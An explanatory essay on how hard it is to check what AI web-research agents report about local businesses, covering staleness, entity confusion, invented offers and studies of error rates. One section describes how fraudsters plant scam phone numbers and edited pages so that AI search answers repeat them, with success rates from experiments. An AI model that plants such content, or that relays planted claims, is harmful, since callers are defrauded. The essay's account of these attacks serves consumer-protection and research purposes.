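# Checking what AI agents report about local businesses

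## Why a report on local businesses is quick to produce and slow to check

A web-research agent is an AI system that searches the web in several steps, reads some of the pages it finds and writes a report from them. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. People use them to review scientific literature, compare products, and list the dentists, garages or plumbers in a town with their phone numbers, hours and prices. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to such tools, describes a cycle that most of them now share, in which the agent plans some queries, retrieves and reads pages, updates its notes, and repeats these steps until it has enough to write the report.

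In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the agent using just three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a short extract called a snippet. A fetch returns the text of one page. At each step, the language model chooses what to search for, which page to open or whether to stop. Once it stops, it writes the report from what it has collected.

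The agent works from what somebody has published about a plumber. A primary source has first-hand authority over a fact. The plumber is the primary source for his prices, and the licensing board is the primary source for his licence. A directory, a "ten best plumbers" article or a review site is a secondary source, which repeats what another source supplied.

### Forty plumbers, 240 claims

Suppose a user asks an agent for 40 plumbers in one town, with six facts about each: whether the firm is still in business, its phone number, its hours, its call-out fee (the charge for a visit, before any repair), whether it takes emergency jobs, and whether it holds a licence. The report then contains 40 × 6 = 240 claims, each a checkable statement about one business, such as "open on Sundays".

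*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) made up of jobs like this one. The agent has to find everything that fits a request, then fill in the same columns for each item. The work is easy for people but very slow. In a trial with 30 participants, one table took an average of 2.33 hours and 44 web pages, while an agent can return the plumber table in minutes.

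Checking the report takes longer. The surest way to check most of the six facts is to ask the business by phone, by message or in person. We assume this takes six minutes per business, including the time to dial, wait, ask the questions, note the answers and call again if nobody picks up.

40 businesses × 6 minutes = 240 minutes = 4 hours

Six minutes per plumber is only an assumption, and the real figure depends on how often plumbers answer the phone. At three minutes the job takes two hours, and at ten it takes nearly seven, while the agent needed only a few minutes. The gap widens with longer lists, since 400 plumbers at six minutes each would take the caller 40 hours, a full working week, and the agent would only need a longer run.

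Spending four hours on the phone to check the table defeats the purpose of using an agent. Anyone with a list of names and numbers could have filled in the table in the same four hours, so the agent has saved only the work of compiling the list. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), an essay on academics who hand their research to agents, describes the same shift of labour from production to inspection. It predicts that most errors will get through by ordinary inattention, when a tired reader quickly approves plausible output.

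Some people need only a few of the 240 claims. Someone with a burst pipe needs one plumber who comes, and they test the phone number by making a call they would have made anyway. The four hours of checking matter to people who rely on the whole table, such as a letting agent who gives it to tenants or a researcher who wants to count how many plumbers in the town work at night. They may settle for a sample audit, which means checking a random part of the table and using the result to estimate the error in the rest. An AI assistant can also make some calls. The Indian Express' *Google’s Gemini AI assistant can now call businesses for you* describes an experimental feature that does this, limited to owners of one phone model in the United States.

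The letting agent also has to decide whether to count wrong claims or businesses with at least one wrong claim. Ten wrong claims out of 240 give a claim-level error rate of about 4 per cent. If those ten claims are about ten different plumbers, the business-level error rate is 25 per cent. A tenant who picks one plumber and depends on everything in that row will care more about the business-level rate.

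### Hard to find, or hard to check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei uses "asymmetry of verification" to mean that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and Wei cites Brandolini's law here, the quip that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it.

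BrowseComp, a well-known benchmark for web-research agents, was designed so that its questions, like a sudoku, are hard to solve but easy to check. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes how the benchmark's makers wrote its 1,266 questions. A question-writer started with the answer, which was a person, place or thing, and built the question from properties that together fit only that answer. One question asks for a short-lived television series of the 1990s whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, another who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third whose father spent more than three decades in law enforcement. The writers also made sure that another person could not find the answer within ten minutes. Finding the series may mean opening hundreds of pages, but anyone can check a proposed title by looking up the cast.

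Agents have become very good at this. When BrowseComp came out in 2025, most systems correctly answered fewer than one question in ten and the best answered about half, according to Allabadi and colleagues. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, lists scores of 91.5 per cent for the company's new model and 90.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

An agent that can track down an obscure television series can presumably find a plumber's website too. But the plumber table is harder to check. Almost any phone number with the right area code looks correct, and so does any call-out fee in the usual range. A cast list can show that a series is wrong, but there may be nothing online to show that a fee is wrong, because many plumbers have never published theirs. Someone then has to ask the plumber or visit the shop.

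Producing a correct table takes about as much work as checking one, because both require the calls. The imbalance arises because the agent can deliver a table that looks correct without making any calls. Yu and colleagues describe a failure of this kind, in which the agent has too little evidence for a required part of the report and the model fills the gap with what it absorbed in training. A column headed "call-out fee" with 40 cells to fill encourages this kind of error. When no source contains the claim, the error is a fabrication, and it looks the same on the page as the correct entries around it.

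Wei also argues that AI systems will learn fastest where checking is easy, and he lists five properties that make it easy: an agreed truth, a check that takes seconds, the ability to check many answers at once, little noise in the result, and a score with degrees. The plumber table does well on agreed truth, since a phone number either reaches the firm or doesn't, and the share of correct claims would make a decent graded score. But the checks are slow and hard to do in bulk, because each one takes minutes of two people's time. The results are also noisy, because whoever answers the phone may misremember the weekend rate. If Wei is right about training, a score of 91.5 per cent on BrowseComp is weak evidence of how well a system will do on tables of plumbers.

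Benchmark designers have met the same problem and mostly avoided it. *WideSearch* (Wong and colleagues) includes a task only if its answers stay fixed over time and anyone can find them through a search engine. Few of the six plumber facts would qualify. *LocalSearchBench* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2025) does cover local businesses, with over 1.3 million in nine Chinese cities, taken from the 2025 records of a local-services platform. It ties every question to a fixed date and rewrites the businesses' identities, locations and contact details to protect privacy. Both steps make sense for a repeatable test, but they affect the reference standard, which is whatever a study treats as the truth when it scores a claim. Here it is a frozen database, and nobody can check it by ringing the merchants listed in it.

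Science has a related problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 AI systems that carry out research and found that 83 per cent came with published code, but only 38 per cent came with the random seeds or run logs that an outsider would need to reproduce a result. Somebody could release those missing files, whereas there is no record of a business's call-out fee to release until somebody rings up and asks.

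Checking a list of local businesses also involves different work from checking a scientific paper. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) breaks the checking of a paper into parts, including identifying the main claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering unstated assumptions and testing whether the evidence supports the claim. A table of plumbers already has one claim per cell and hardly any argument connecting them, so nearly all the work is in getting the evidence.

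### A correct check goes out of date

Wei points out that work done in advance can make checking easy, as when an answer key lets anyone mark a maths competition. Four hours on the phone would produce such a key for the 40 plumbers, but it would start to go out of date the same evening.

Addresses, hours, phone numbers and service areas change, and the many pages that list them do not all change at the same time. Localogy's *AI Hallucinations Pose Risks for Local Businesses*, an article on a trade site that also recommends a monitoring tool to its readers, gives this as one reason AI systems get local businesses wrong. A stale claim is one that used to be true but no longer is. Unlike a fabricated claim, it has a real source, and often several.

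Localogy gives no rate for these changes. If, for illustration, each claim had a 1 per cent chance of becoming false in any month, a table with no errors on the day of the calls would contain about 7 false claims out of 240 after three months, and about 27 after a year. In reality, the six facts would go out of date at different rates. Hours can change with every public holiday, a phone number may last for decades, and many licences carry an expiry date that anyone can read in advance.

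The date of each check therefore belongs beside the claim, as in "number confirmed by phone, 7 October 2026". The date the agent fetched a page is a poor substitute, since a page fetched this morning may have been published four years ago. *Epistemic Infrastructures* points out that anything that makes a paper easier to check benefits every later reader. A checked table of plumbers benefits later readers too, but only until its facts go out of date.

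### Which errors come to light

User complaints can't replace checking, because they reveal only certain errors. People complain about a dead phone number because they discover the mistake when they call, but if they read that an open shop has closed, they go somewhere else and never find out. For each of the six facts, users notice some kinds of error and miss others.

| Fact | Error the user is likely to discover | Error the user is unlikely to discover |
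|---|---|---|
| Still trading | A closed firm appears as open, and the line is dead | An open firm appears as closed, so nobody rings |
| Phone number | The number reaches a stranger | The cell is empty although the firm has a number, so the user tries the next row |
| Hours | "Open" on a day when nobody answers | "Shut" on a day when the firm works |
| Call-out fee | Too low, and the plumber quotes more | Too high, so the user picks a cheaper row |
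| Emergency service | "Yes", and nobody comes at night | "No", although the firm would have come |
| Licence | Few, unless the job goes wrong and someone looks into it | "Licensed" after the licence has lapsed, or "unlicensed" when it is in order |

Errors in the licence row are the most worrying, because a tap fitted by an unlicensed plumber may work well and the customer may never find out. Plumbers the agent left out of the table are just as hard to notice.

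Complaints therefore undercount errors, and they miss almost all of the errors that turn customers away. A developer who judged an agent by the complaints about it would think it had improved if it marked every doubtful business as closed.

The plumber loses from this too, and knows no more about it than the customer does. Search Engine Journal's *AI Answers About Your Locations Are Often Wrong*, an article for marketers, notes that no report alerts a business when an AI answer gives the wrong hours or describes it as closed. Google attaches a feedback link to its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, but the link helps only after someone has noticed the error.

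### Three questions about one phone number

Suppose the agent gives a phone number for one of the 40 plumbers and cites a directory page. Checking the number could mean checking whether the page lists it for that plumber, whether the entry was correct when someone wrote it, or whether the number reaches the plumber today.

An agent can report the wrong phone number for a plumber in several ways. It may take the number of a similarly named firm one line further down the page. This is called entity confusion, which means attaching a fact about one business to another. The agent may also copy the directory entry faithfully when the entry had a wrong digit from the start. Or the entry may have been correct until the plumber changed his number last spring. Even a number with no source may turn out to work.

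To test citation support, a reader checks whether the cited page contains what the report attributes to it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that agents link every key claim to specific evidence, so that readers can do this with little effort. Even with such links, the check needs some care. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by nine AI research agents and found that the unsupported numbers were mostly real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. A checker that only looked for the value somewhere in the agent's files accepted almost all of them. Similarly, searching a directory page for a number would wrongly confirm it if the number belonged to another business on the page.

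The stricter checker in *Beyond fabrication*, which traced each number to the result it was supposed to describe, failed to certify many claims that did have a proper origin. A failed check therefore doesn't prove a claim false, and a checker needs three verdicts: confirmed if the evidence supports the claim, contradicted if the evidence conflicts with it, and unsupported if the evidence does neither. If a plumber never answers the phone, any call-out fee the table lists for him is unsupported.

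A phone call tests whether a claim is true today. If the plumber confirms the number, the user doesn't need to check the directory. If he says it is wrong, the call alone doesn't show whether the agent misread the page, the directory had the wrong number or the number changed. Anyone who wants to know how far to trust the other 39 rows has to find out which happened. Software can compare a claim with its cited page in seconds, but a table can pass that comparison in all 240 cells and still contain a disconnected number.

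## How facts about a business reach the agent, and where they go wrong

Suppose one of the 40 plumbers changed his phone number in March and the agent compiles its table in October. For the new number to reach the table, the plumber has to update his website and map profile, the directories that list him have to pick up the change, a search engine has to index a page with the new number, and the agent has to open that page. The old number has been online for years, so it is already in all of these places.

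### From the plumber to the directories

A plumber who changes phone numbers may update the van but forget the website, or correct the contact page but leave the old number in the footer of every other page. An agent that opens one of those other pages will take an outdated number from a primary source.

The owner also has to update his map profile, the entry people see when they look up his firm on a map service. Google calls its version Business Profile, and an owner can claim it to control its contents. PPC Land (2026), a news site for advertisers, describes the profile as the main source of business data for Google Maps, Google Search and Gemini, Google's AI model. But a correct profile doesn't guarantee a correct answer. PPC Land reports complaints from marketers that Google's AI Overviews showed wrong phone numbers even though the profiles had the right ones.

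A directory may have copied the plumber's details from another site or bought them from a data reseller, a company that collects and sells business records, without ever hearing from him. If the copy dates from before March, the directory will show the old number until someone corrects the entry or loads a newer file. Five directories may all show the old number because they got it from the same record.

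### The index and the stored copy

A search engine answers an agent's query from an index, a stored record of pages it collected earlier, so it can return content from a page that no longer exists. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) set up websites and tested whether chatbots would stop using their content after the sites were taken offline or, separately, after they added a robots.txt file, the standard notice asking automated visitors to stay away. Of 18 chatbots, 12 kept returning the content in both conditions, and only Duck.ai stopped in both. The researchers suspect that the chatbots had indexed the content beforehand, in which case blocking them later can't undo it. A plumber could therefore delete his old contact page and still find its number in a chatbot's answer.

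The index also includes content farms, which are sites that publish shallow, keyword-stuffed articles to climb the search rankings. "Best plumbers near you" is an obvious subject for them. *SafeSearch* (2025), a study of how unreliable search results affect agents, flagged 380 of 8,933 results (4.3 per cent) as probable content farms.

Even if the agent picks the plumber's own site from the results, it may not get the current page. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of how AI search services retrieve pages, found that OpenAI's service often fetched the new version of a page but still answered from an old copy. Services also reuse pages they fetched for other users. So if the plumber sees in his site's log that OpenAI visited on Tuesday, he can't conclude that the customer who asked that day got the new number.

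The same study found that a page that fails to load once can stay out of answers even after its owner repairs it, because services continue to treat it as broken. Some answers also cover only the first part of a long page, with no notice that the rest is missing. Cutting pages short saves money, because AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text, and one question about a two-megabyte page can use about 760,000 tokens with Anthropic's service. A plumber's home page is rarely that long, but an alphabetical directory of every tradesman in the county might be, and a cut could remove the businesses near the end.

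### Why the agent reads somebody else's page

The plumber's own site is the best place online to find his number, yet agents often build their answers from other pages. In *AX is the New AEO*, Finder, Elovic and colleagues (2026) measured how much this depends on whether an agent can read the site. "AX" stands for "agent experience", meaning how well a site works for an agent reading it. The researchers work for ora, a company that scores websites on agent experience, and they used ora's own scores, so the company has an interest in the result.

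Researchers compared 528 businesses whose websites were easy for agents to read with 528 whose websites were hard to read. They matched the two groups on how well known the businesses were, how much information AI models already had about them, and how widely other websites mentioned them. Four agent systems then answered questions about each business's prices, features and setup, in a total of 37,927 runs.

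The business's own pages supplied 78 per cent of the finished answer when the site was easy to read and 58 per cent when it was hard to read. The share from web search rose from 12 to 25 per cent. When agents could get no further on a site, they still answered in about 99 per cent of runs, using whatever they found elsewhere. In one run, the website of the software company HashiCorp blocked the agent twice. The agent searched the web seven times and ended up on two competitors' blogs.

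Most of these businesses sell software or trade online, so the percentages may not hold for plumbers, but the barriers can arise on any website. One is the deliberate blocking of crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages in bulk. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, whose network carries over 16 per cent of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. Between then and January 2026, nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers such as Google's.

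Websites have a reason to block AI crawlers. In Cloudflare's data from mid-2025, Google's search crawler collected about 14 pages for each visitor it sent back, while OpenAI's collected 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. A newspaper that depends on visitors loses from this exchange. A plumber would be happy for any crawler to collect his phone number, but his site may be blocking them because of a default setting he has never seen. A site can admit an agent that opens one page for one user and still refuse bulk crawlers, but some sites refuse both.

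Other barriers come from the way people build pages. Many pages arrive almost empty, and JavaScript code then fills them in inside the visitor's browser. Finder and colleagues note that most agents don't run such code by default, so a page that a customer can read easily can be almost blank for an agent. An agent could easily miss a price list inside an online booking form for this reason. Agents also tend to discard whatever they can't turn into text, so they may miss a café menu published as a photograph, although some AI models can read a picture if the agent passes it on.

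Some pages open only to subscribers or members. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) stored real search results for an experiment on manipulated web pages. They could get only the snippet for about 30 per cent of the ordinary results, because paywalls and limits on automated copying blocked the full page. An agent faces the same difficulty if a plumber posts his call-out fee only in a neighbourhood group that requires a login.

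If a plumber has no website, the agent can read nothing he published himself, except perhaps a map profile. The rest of his row comes from what other people have published about him.

When an agent relies on outside pages, the main problem is missing facts. In a smaller part of the study, where Finder and colleagues could check the facts, answers that drew on outside sources left out 45 per cent of the facts the user had asked for, against 29 per cent for answers built from the business's own site. They also got slightly more facts wrong (6 per cent against 4). A table with a column for every fact makes the gaps easy to see, unless the model fills them with guesses.

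### When the sentence itself is wrong

After the agent has collected web pages, the language model still has to match each fact to the right business. The best-documented failures at this step come from Google's AI search features, which also turn web pages into statements about a business, though they write short answers instead of tables.

Anna Mae's Bakery and Restaurant in Millbank, Ontario, shares its name with a bakery in Illinois. In July 2026, the Illinois bakery had just announced it was closing, and an AI Overview reported that the Ontario one would close on July 31. The owner, Amanda Herrfort, told CTV News that customers had begun asking about a closure before she saw the summary in a screenshot someone sent her.

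This is a clear case of entity confusion. A bakery called Anna Mae's was closing, but it was in another province. Google told CTV News that problems can arise when the web lacks high-quality information on a topic. That explanation is weak here because Herrfort's own website came up normally in a search and mentioned no closure. Comparing the town in the announcement with the town in the question would have caught the mistake. Herrfort typed a correction into Google's AI search and received an apology and a promise to fix the problem. The summary changed, but her account doesn't show whether her message was the reason.

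Phone numbers can go wrong in the same way. Ellis, in *Time to check your phone numbers in AI Overviews*, a 2024 article sponsored by the marketing-software company Semrush, describes a search for the phone number of Sterling Sky, a Canadian marketing agency. The AI Overview confused the agency with a trampoline park in the United States. Two plumbers with nearly the same name in neighbouring towns are even more likely to be confused.

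The cause is much less clear for the Viridian Bookshop in Willoughby, Ohio, which opened in October 2025. Weitzenkamp (2026) reports in *Willoughby Bookstore Confronts Google AI Error Claiming It Was Permanently Closed* that a customer walked in the following July and told the owner, Chanel Bush, that Google's AI Overview described the shop as permanently closed. The customer had decided not to visit a few weeks earlier because of it. Bush had already claimed her Business Profile.

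Bush told News 5 Cleveland that the summary had placed the closed shop at 4041 Erie Street, but the real one is at 4081. The wrong address might have belonged to another business that had closed, or someone might have mistyped it on a web page. Bush called this "all speculation at this point". Each time she asked Google's AI for its source, it gave a different one.

The error was also intermittent. Bush told Weitzenkamp that the summary would become correct and then change back to "permanently closed", and that at one point it read as if the shop had never existed. When News 5 Cleveland ran the search, the shop appeared as open. One correct search result therefore doesn't prove that other customers see the same answer.

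In August 2025, customers of Stefanina's, a family pizzeria in Wentzville, Missouri, began demanding offers it had never made. According to PMQ, a trade magazine for pizzerias, the offers came from Google's AI: a second pizza for $4 with a small one at the regular price, and a large pizza for the price of a small. Some customers grew angry when the manager, Eva Gannon, refused to honour the deals. On Facebook, the family asked people to stop using Google AI to look up its specials.

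Gannon said the restaurant had never run the $4 offer. If she is right, the claim was never true, so it wasn't just out of date. Google's AI seems to have made the offer up, although it could have attributed another pizzeria's offer to the restaurant. That mistake would have led to the same complaints, and PMQ doesn't report that anyone looked for such an offer. *Small Business Battles Google AI After Customers Demand Nonexistent Discounts* (Hartzer, 2025), a post on a marketing consultant's blog, includes a screenshot showing that Google's answer came with a warning that the restaurant might not honour the specials, but the warning gave customers no way to tell a real offer from an invented one.

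The wording of a question sometimes seems to trigger the error. A customer of Esin, a restaurant in Danville, California, asked Google what time it closed that day. Google's AI replied that the restaurant would close permanently in March 2027 and recommended the pot roast and the lemon meringue tart for a last meal. World Journal's *谷歌AI誤稱餐廳將永久歇業 店主出招馴服*, a Chinese-language account of a story first reported by SFGATE, attributes this to confusion between closing time and closing down. The owner got the same answer on every device he tried. When he asked for the source, the AI cited a Yelp post that he couldn't find.

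### Numbers that somebody planted

Nobody in these cases was trying to deceive the agent, but anyone who wants to intercept a company's customers can publish their own phone number beside its name and wait for an AI system to repeat it. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026), relaying a report in Wired, explains how this probably works. Fraudsters post the number on obscure websites. Someone then searches for the company's number, calls the one in the AI Overview, and reaches a person posing as a company representative who tries to get their payment details.

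Android Authority describes a business owner, Alex Rivlin, who was looking for the cruise line Royal Caribbean to book a shuttle. He called the number in an AI Overview and gave his card details, and unauthorised charges followed. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* adds a case from India, where a user called a number for the delivery service Swiggy Instamart. The person who answered asked the user to share their screen and accept a request for money. Swiggy Instamart has no phone number, only support by chat, so the correct entry in a table would have been an empty cell.

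Security companies have traced some of the planted numbers to their sources. They sell protection against online fraud, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but their reports are specific. CYJAX found over 154 web addresses posing as support pages for 14 airlines, including KLM and Delta. Aurascape reported a campaign that spread scam airline numbers through hacked government and university websites, WordPress blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. ZeroFox also warns that criminals use addresses ending in .edu and .gov to make false information look credible.

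Spreading the number across different kinds of site probably helps the fraud. Chen and colleagues tested this with product and service recommendations. They mixed invented pages into real search results on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and counted how often AI models recommended what the pages promoted. Across 13 models, the rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. The rate rose with the number of distinct sources that backed the false claim, but repeating a single source made no difference.

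These rates assume that the attacker has already got the pages into the search results, which is hard for some queries. Getting a model to copy a false phone number may well be easier than getting it to recommend a brand, because nothing about the number looks implausible. Small edits to well-known sites can also get false text into a report. Finder and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which researchers changed a single Reddit or Wikipedia page, sometimes by as few as 13 words, and web-research agents cited the planted text in 38 to 51 per cent of their reports.

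The reported victims were mostly looking for large companies, whose support lines attract many callers, and a single plumber is a less valuable target. In plumbing, the more likely danger is a fake listing, an entry in a map or directory for a firm that doesn't exist or doesn't work from that address. Such entries were a problem on online maps long before AI agents began reading them. A fake plumber could fill a whole row of the table, and calling the number wouldn't expose him, because somebody would answer and confirm every detail.

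### What a reader of the report could notice

Some of these failures leave a trace in the finished table, if the agent names its sources and the reader opens them.

| What went wrong | What the reader could notice | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A directory kept the old number | The source is a directory, perhaps with an old date | The number has changed |
| The agent used an old copy of a page | The live page has a different number | The agent's copy once matched the page |
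| The service cut a long page short | An empty cell, or a number from elsewhere | The right number was further down the page |
| The plumber's site blocked the agent | Every source in the row belongs to someone else | The agent tried his site and failed |
| The model mixed up two firms | The cited page gives another town or street | Nothing, if the reader compares the addresses |
| The model invented an offer | The cited page has no such offer | Whether the offer came from some other page |
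| A fraudster planted the number | An odd host, such as a university page for an airline's number | Who answers the phone |

An agent could remove some of the guesswork by reporting its failures, such as a site that didn't load. In the study by Finder and colleagues, 16 per cent of answers about hard-to-read sites included a statement that the agent couldn't reach the business, against 4 per cent for easy-to-read ones. An answer without such a statement may still come entirely from other people's pages.

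The trace can also mislead. If the agent used an old copy of the plumber's page, a reader who follows the link will find the new number and may conclude that the agent misread the page or made up the old one. If someone planted a false number on the page, it will match the number in the table, so a reader who checks only for a match will accept it.

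## How often the answers are wrong, and what each study counted as true

Published error rates for AI answers about businesses range from about 2 per cent to more than 50 per cent. Some AI systems are more accurate than others, but much of the range comes from how researchers measured errors. Some counted wrong claims, while others counted businesses with at least one wrong claim. They also checked the answers against different sources, such as a Google profile, a company register or an employee's own knowledge.

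These studies mostly tested AI assistants that search the web and reply with a paragraph or a short list. A web-research agent reads more pages before it answers, so it may get fewer claims wrong. But it also fills in more table cells for each business, so each row has more chances to contain an error.

### Closed cafés in Bali

In *Invisible to the Machine*, Pitenin (2026) compared AI recommendations with a list of every café, restaurant and bar he could find on Google in Canggu and Ubud, Bali. Norly, the company that ran and paid for the study, sells review-management and AI-visibility tools to hospitality businesses. Pitenin published his hypotheses and analysis plan before he collected the main data, which left less room for Norly's commercial interest to affect the results.

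Google's database returns at most 20 places per query, so Pitenin divided the map into cells and split any cell that returned 20 places into four smaller ones. This gave him 4,776 venues. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, all with web search, 96 questions, such as where to work on a laptop or take a date. He repeated the questions over seven days and collected 2,208 answers, with 12,439 valid mentions of venues.

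In 93 of those mentions, an assistant recommended one of 14 venues that had permanently closed. Only one name looked invented, and it came up ten times. Pitenin concludes that outdated information is the practical problem and that fabrication is very rare.

He attributes this to the reviews, blog posts and "best of" lists that stay online after a café closes. Assistants were more likely to recommend venues with many reviews, a website and plenty of mentions elsewhere, all of which can outlast the business.

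VOYGR's *LLM Local Search Benchmark*, an early 2026 test by a company that sells business-checking software, had similar results. Without web search, Claude listed five yoga studios in a district of Portland, with class prices and descriptions of the instructors, but four of the studios didn't exist. When VOYGR asked for help booking a table at a closed restaurant in Buenos Aires, all seven set-ups gave booking advice, including the four with search. Searching probably prevents many fabrications, but it helps less with closures.

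Pitenin's conclusion is less secure than it looks from the figures of 93 and 10, because he couldn't trace many of the names. His list had no match for 2,452 mentions. He identified 941 of them as nicknames, former names or other spellings of listed venues, which left 1,511. These include the 93 mentions of closed venues, the 10 of the invented one and about 60 of real venues outside the two areas. For most of the rest, about 1,340 mentions, nobody knows whether the venue exists. They make up nearly 11 per cent of all valid mentions.

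If just 83 of those 1,340 mentions (about 6 per cent) were inventions and none were closed venues, fabrication would be as common as staleness. Pitenin also required strong evidence before he called a name invented, so doubtful names stayed in the unresolved group.

However, most of the names he traced were ordinary variants, and many of the untraced ones may be too. Others may be closed venues, which would support his conclusion. Staleness was probably more common than fabrication in Bali, but the study can't show that fabrication was close to zero.

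The count of closed venues is also uncertain. Pitenin checked for closures on the web, so a café that shut last month but still appeared as open on Google would count as a good recommendation. His software also matched each mention to a venue, and an audit of 100 matches put its accuracy at 98 to 99 per cent. At that rate, 110 to 220 of the roughly 10,900 matched mentions would be wrong, more than the 93 mentions of closed venues.

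The full list let Pitenin measure how many businesses the assistants left out, which most studies can't do. The assistants never recommended 85.6 per cent of the venues. Short answers can't include thousands of cafés, but the assistants also left out 72.6 per cent of the venues with at least 50 Google ratings.

### Claims that the evidence couldn't settle

Pitenin tested whether each venue existed and was still open, which is only one of the six facts in the plumber table. An audit by Empirank, published in August 2026, covered a wider range of claims. Empirank is a research firm in answer engine optimisation, the trade of improving how businesses appear in AI answers.

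According to PPC Land (2026), Empirank's founder, James Tandy, began with a pool of 3,000 businesses and kept those that an OpenAI model with web search recommended in reply to local queries. He dropped nine recommendations because he couldn't be sure which business they referred to. There were 1,257 testable claims about the remaining 182 businesses.

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 749 | 59.6% |
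| Contradicted | 24 | 1.9% |
| Unsupported | 479 | 38.1% |
| Ambiguous | 5 | 0.4% |

The true error rate depends on how many of the 484 claims in the last two rows are false. The number of wrong claims could be anywhere from 24 (the contradicted claims alone) to 508 (if all 484 are also false).

Lowest possible rate: 24 ÷ 1,257 = 1.9 per cent

Highest possible rate: (24 + 479 + 5) ÷ 1,257 = 40.4 per cent

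Even this range assumes that every "confirmed" and "contradicted" label is right. AI agents did the quality control, with no human reviewers, so some labels may be wrong.

Empirank also reports that 96.9 per cent of the claims it could settle were correct. The rate may be higher or lower among the claims it could not settle, because a claim without evidence may be a guess by the model or a true fact that nobody has published.

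Accreditations, such as trade licences and professional memberships, were the hardest claims to settle. Empirank confirmed only 5 of 26, mostly because it found no evidence about the others. The plumber table has a column of such claims.

The audit confirmed 181 of 182 identity claims, but Tandy had already removed the businesses he couldn't identify, so a high score was almost guaranteed. Excluding identity claims lowers the share of claims confirmed from 60 to 53 per cent.

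Empirank labeled no claims as outdated, although Pitenin found outdated information to be the main problem. The two results are compatible because a page with today's opening hours can contradict an answer, but only an older record can show that the answer was once true.

### From wrong claims to wrong rows

The 24 contradicted claims made up 1.9 per cent of claims, but they were about 20 different businesses, or 11.0 per cent of businesses. Five of those 20 businesses had at least one error that Empirank rated as high severity.

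The increase is what one would expect when each business has several claims. The average here was 1,257 ÷ 182, or about 6.9. If errors fell independently, each claim would have a 98.09 per cent chance of escaping contradiction, and the chance of at least one contradicted claim per business would be:

1 − 0.9809^6.9 ≈ 12.5 per cent

That would be about 23 businesses. The real number was 20 because a few businesses had more than one error.

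The same formula gives a range for the plumber table, which has six claims per row. If 1.9 per cent of claims were wrong, about 4 of the 40 plumbers would have an error somewhere in their row, and if 40.4 per cent were wrong, about 38 would. The figure of 38 would be lower if the wrong claims were concentrated among a few plumbers with little information online.

The share of businesses with at least one false answer also depends on how many questions the researchers ask. Searchable, a company that sells AI-visibility tracking, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity more than 72,000 questions about British high street retailers and compared the answers with verified information about each retailer. Retail Focus' *Nearly two thirds of UK high street retailers suffer from AI chatbot* reports that one answer in 16 was false, but its headline uses the share of retailers with at least one false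 answer, which was 64 per cent.

In another Searchable test, AI answers contained at least one problem for 93 per cent of 165 London businesses. Lagonsin (2026), in *London SMEs suffer AI misinformation in search tests*, writes that the company checked the answers against LinkedIn profiles and Companies House, the UK's company register. The test used 13,365 questions, 81 for each business. If errors were independent, an error rate of just over 3 per cent per question would be enough to give 93 per cent of businesses at least one wrong answer.

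The 93 per cent also includes businesses for which a basic fact was missing rather than wrong. Search Engine Journal reports that the answers got at least one fact wrong for half of the smaller businesses and 32 per cent of the larger ones.

### When a Google profile is the answer key

Insites' *Does ChatGPT hallucinate local businesses?* covers the most small firms. Insites, which sells an AI-visibility platform, asked ChatGPT and Perplexity about 10,000 local businesses in the United States and checked the answers against each firm's Google Business Profile.

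| Result, where the assistant found the business | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All details match the profile | 55.6% | 48.1% |
| Different phone number | 30.1% | 38.8% |
| Different website | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| Different business name | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| Nothing matches | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The first row is a business-level result, so it is fairer to compare it with Empirank's 11.0 per cent of businesses than with its 1.9 per cent of claims. Even then, the Insites figures are four to five times as high. The difference could come from the businesses, the questions or the AI systems, but the reference standard also matters.

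Insites counts phone numbers as wrong when they don't match a firm's profile, but it admits that some of them are right. Many firms use call-tracking numbers, which forward to the usual line and show which advertisement brought in a call. Customers can reach the firm on such a number even though it doesn't match the profile. Insites also acknowledges that profiles can be out of date.

An outdated profile can make an assistant look worse or better than it is. Take the plumber who changed his number in March:

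| The assistant gives | The profile has the new number | The profile still has the old number |
|---|---|---|
| The new number | Right, and scored as right | Right, but scored as wrong |
| The old number | Wrong, and scored as wrong | Wrong, but scored as right |

Scoring answers against business profiles can rank a less accurate assistant above a more accurate one. Suppose 10 of 100 plumbers have an old phone number on their profiles. An assistant that reads the plumbers' own websites and gives all 100 numbers correctly would score 90 per cent, while one that copies the profiles would give 10 old numbers and score 100 per cent.

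SOCi, a marketing-software company, found that business information was 68.3 per cent accurate on ChatGPT, 68.0 per cent on Perplexity and 100 per cent on Gemini, which draws on Google Maps. Search Engine Land's *AI local visibility is up to 30x harder than ranking in Google* reports that the wider study covered nearly 350,000 locations of 2,751 chains. If SOCi used Google's own listings as its reference standard, it was checking Gemini's answers against their source, which may explain the perfect score. Searchable's retail test used a different reference and found that 5 per cent of Gemini's answers were wrong.

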